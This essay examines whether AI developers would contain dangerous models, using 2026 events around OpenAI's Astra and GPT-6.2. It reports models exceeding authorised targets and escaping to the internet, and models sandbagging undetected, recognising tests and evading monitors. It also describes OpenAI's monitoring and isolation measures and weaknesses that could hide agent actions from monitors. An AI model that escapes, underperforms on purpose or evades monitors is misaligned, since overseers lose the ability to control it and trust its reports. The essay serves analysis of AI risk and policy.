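| 10 August | Offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an older model |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating |
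| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, first to selected organisations and then to paying users |
| 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models after an agent got onto the internet |
| Late September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to the Wall Street Journal |
| 1 October | Resumed training, without internet access |
| 17 November | Published the safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as both went on sale |

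The table has evidence for the sceptics' view that companies hold dangerous things back. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

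These precautions cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company that thought its models were harmless would have little reason to take these precautions.

But the pauses were narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's own post describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release, plus the hold on the largest run. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote more broadly that the company had paused its frontier training. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

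OpenAI then released a model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical. In an OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, meant for everyday work, reached 50.5%. It surpassed GPT-6 Astra on this test in less than eleven weeks, at one fifth of the price.

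By December 2026, OpenAI had ended both training pauses and put two more Critical models on sale. It had delayed and restricted its dangerous models without containing them.

A sceptic can reply that the public never gets the dangerous model, only a version that refuses dangerous requests, and this is partly right. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tightened the default limits for GPT-6.2 so much further that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. At launch, only a small approved group could use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals.

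However, the product still has the ability. Safeguards make it safer by keeping the public from using that ability, but they sometimes fail. Astra let through 8.5% of the forbidden requests in that test. GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI had to adjust both models before release.

### Whether the developer would notice

A developer can't contain a danger it hasn't recognised. After only a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, which suggests that its tests can detect a change quickly. But it had missed the early signs of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and it concedes in its incident report that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

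Even careful tests can give opposite impressions of whether a model is safer than its predecessor. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. But in AISI's tests, Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks far more often than Sol. The tests measured different things, so both may be accurate, but anyone who saw only one would be badly misled about Astra.

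The results for GPT-6.2 are also mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reviews the safety report and finds that OpenAI's broader biology tests showed a slight decline, while an outside firm, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. In cybersecurity, AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra among the leading models, but another firm, Irregular, found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

Mowshowitz suspects that the model did worse because it sensed it was being tested, whether or not it chose to. His evidence is thin, since tests can disagree for many other reasons. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without being caught. If models get better at this, a dangerous model may look safer than it is, and its developer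 may release it in good faith.

### Whether the developer could keep it in

Containment can fail because the system gets out and acts, or because somebody takes a copy. A lot of evidence about systems getting out emerged in 2026.

After the July break-in, OpenAI cut many of its training systems' internet connections, but kept some for logging in and for recording measurements. It then had teams of agents look for ways out. The agents found flaws in almost every remaining service, which gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its maintainers had corrected the code in February without realising that the bug was a security risk, but had not released a new version.

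OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and reports that no route was both easy to exploit and easy to hide from its monitors. It now trains its most capable models without internet access. Outsiders can't yet confirm that these measures are enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

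Monitoring may catch an escape early enough to limit the damage. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must then stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is short compared with the two and a half days that the July agents spent inside Hugging Face. But monitoring helps only if it detects the escape, and Astra sometimes evaded monitors when researchers asked it to attempt sabotage. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

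Under OpenAI's current rules, its most capable models train with no connection to the internet, but customers can have the finished models browse the web and fill in forms. The rules are stricter during training because the models haven't yet been through OpenAI's safety checks. The safety argument for withholding a model assumes that it is less dangerous inside the company than on the market, but a developer can also cause harm with a model it doesn't release. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the September escape also involved a research model.

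There is less evidence about theft. AI Frontiers claims that there is a strong record of people copying, leaking and stealing AI models, but its best examples are models that developers had published themselves. Users soon made "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama models, and removing the safety training from Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. These examples show how little a stolen model's safeguards would help, but not how likely a theft is. The early leak of Stable Diffusion is a better example, though its developer was about to publish it.

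Better systems are probably harder to contain, which is a problem for the safety argument. The agents that found ways out of OpenAI's network were useful because they were good at hacking. A genuine AI would presumably be better at hacking, so its developer would have more reason to contain it but would be less likely to succeed.

### Who pays if something goes wrong

Some sceptics would say that if OpenAI truly believed Astra was dangerous, it wouldn't sell it. This assumes that OpenAI would suffer most of the harm.

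Suppose a developer gains V by releasing a model. The release causes an expected harm H, meaning the average harm once we allow for how likely each outcome is. The developer bears only a share s of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, and other people bear the rest. Releasing the model pays whenever

V > sH

This can be true even if H is greater than V. In the invented example below, the developer bears 20% of the harm and has three options. All figures are in millions of dollars.

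| Option | Gain to the developer (V) | Expected harm (H) | Developer's share (sH) | Developer's profit (V − sH) | Gain minus all harm (V − H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contain the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release it with safeguards | 450 | 500 | 100 | 350 | −50 |
| Release it without safeguards | 500 | 2,000 | 400 | 100 | −1,500 |

The developer does best by releasing the model with safeguards. The developer can know exactly how much harm to expect, spend money on reducing it, and still release a model whose harm exceeds the developer's gain.

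The choice depends on s. If the developer bears more than 90% of the harm, it will contain the model. If it bears less than about 3%, safeguards cost it more than they save, so it will release the model without them. In between, it will release the model with safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. The real numbers are unknown, so this doesn't prove that releasing Astra was harmful. The table also leaves out the benefits to customers, which could easily outweigh the harm, and it assumes a contained model is harmless, which events in July showed to be wrong.

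The law can change s. Aguirre proposes strict liability for the most autonomous, general and capable systems, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. In the example, a developer that paid for all the harm would lose $50 million by releasing the model with safeguards, so it would contain the model.

But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so even under strict liability its expected loss is $1 billion, or 10% of the expected harm. The incentive to contain a system is therefore weakest, relative to the harm, for the largest disasters, which are the ones people mean when they say nobody would release genuine AI.

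### Rivals, and models that anyone can download

A rival's release further weakens the case for containment. Suppose 90% of the harm in the example would happen anyway because another company sells an equivalent model. A release without safeguards then adds only $200 million of harm, of which the developer bears $40 million. The developer may also earn less because of the competition, but withholding the model would prevent little of the harm.

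Rival companies have nearly equivalent models. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April and sold a model of the same class, with safeguards, two months later.

Many AI companies have promised to delay a model if it has a dangerous ability and the safeguards aren't ready. These promises are the best support for the claim that developers would contain genuine AI, and OpenAI delayed Astra partly because of one. But a promise usually binds only the company that makes it, so a careful company's delay may contain a dangerous ability only until a less careful company catches up. The promises also allow release once the company considers its safeguards good enough.

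Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are generally some months behind the best closed ones. The delay gives defenders time to repair software, but once an open-weight model catches up, nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it.

Some developers have said they want to give AGI away. According to AI Frontiers, Mark Zuckerberg declared in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a similar plan a year later. Companies often abandon such plans, and these two might change their minds if they succeeded in building AGI. But their statements make it hard to maintain that no developer would release genuine AI.

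### Why not keep it and take over the economy?

The economic argument for containment doesn't depend on the AI being dangerous. Its supporters imagine a company with an AI that is better than any human staff. The company starts with an industry that is cheap to enter, undercuts the existing firms, and uses the profits to enter the next one. Selling access would only help its competitors, who could use the AI against it or train their own models on its answers.

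AI companies worry about being copied. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's output). The potential gains are also large. Aguirre argues that companies are racing for a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output.

But a company doesn't have to own every industry to get a share of that money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the owner of a general AI can take over one industry a year, and each one then brings in $10 billion a year. Or the owner can sell 50 industries access to the AI straight away, for $1 billion a year each.

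| After | Total from taking over industries | Total from selling access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 5 years | $150 billion | $250 billion |
| 9 years | $450 billion | $450 billion |
| 12 years | $780 billion | $600 billion |

Taking over industries is better than selling access only if the company can stay ahead for more than nine years. If a rival will have an equally good AI in one or two years, selling access is much better. The calculation changes if the AI can take over twenty industries at once, but then it also has to get factories, licences and customers' trust in each one. Large technology companies with excellent engineers and plenty of money still launch products that nobody wants.

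The company also needs money now, because training and running models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which companies such as Anthropic have to pay for every month. It can't pay that bill with income from industries it might dominate in ten years. AI companies sell even the most dangerous abilities to selected customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales to companies defending themselves against cyberattacks a critical source of revenue.

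Companies also learn from their customers. OpenAI has long argued for releasing stronger models gradually, so that it can find problems in real use and society has time to adapt. It tests Astra on difficult requests from real use and monitors the model whenever customers let it use tools, partly to find out what needs improving.

The argument for gradual deployment is reasonable, though it also suits a company that wants to sell products. Users try things that no tester would think of, and it is better to discover a flaw in a weak model than in a strong one. The argument works best when early failures are small, visible and easy to reverse. A customer can complain about a silly answer, but if an agent takes a stranger's passwords, the stranger may not find out for months. Releases must also be far enough apart to give society time to adapt, and OpenAI released two generations of Critical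 models within eleven weeks.

The economic argument is right that some of the most valuable work may happen inside the company. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has sold that reaches the company's High level for self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI was already using the GPT-6.2 models internally, and it built Control Room, a central system that can stop their tasks, before expanding that use. A company that can use one model to build the next has a strong reason to keep some computing power for itself.

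A company can use a model internally and also sell access to it. Internal use has risks too. OpenAI's safety report describes how a model helping with research could alter test results or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments, which could weaken the safety measures for later models. Containment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent this, because the model could do it without leaving the company's systems.

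### What selling access gives away

When OpenAI sells access to Astra, customers send requests and get answers, while the parameters stay on servers OpenAI controls. OpenAI can watch for misuse, refuse requests, change the price or switch the model off. Anthropic showed how quickly a company can switch a model off when it shut down Fable 5 for everyone in June. The owner of a very powerful system therefore gives up much less by renting it out than the economic argument implies.

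Most other companies with a valuable product also sell it. Nvidia's customers use its chips to build some of the most valuable software in the world. Nvidia could keep the chips and try to build all of that software itself, but it sells them, and nobody concludes that the chips must be bad.

The fact that a model is on sale would suggest it is weak only if companies were less willing to sell strong models than weak ones. They mostly seem more willing, since customers pay more for strong models. Developers do sometimes hold a model back for months, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is reasonable to suspect that the best model on sale is not the best in existence. OpenAI tested Astra for weeks before anyone could buy it, while its customers used GPT-5.6 Sol. But even if companies have stronger models they haven't released, that is no reason to think the models already on sale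 are safe.
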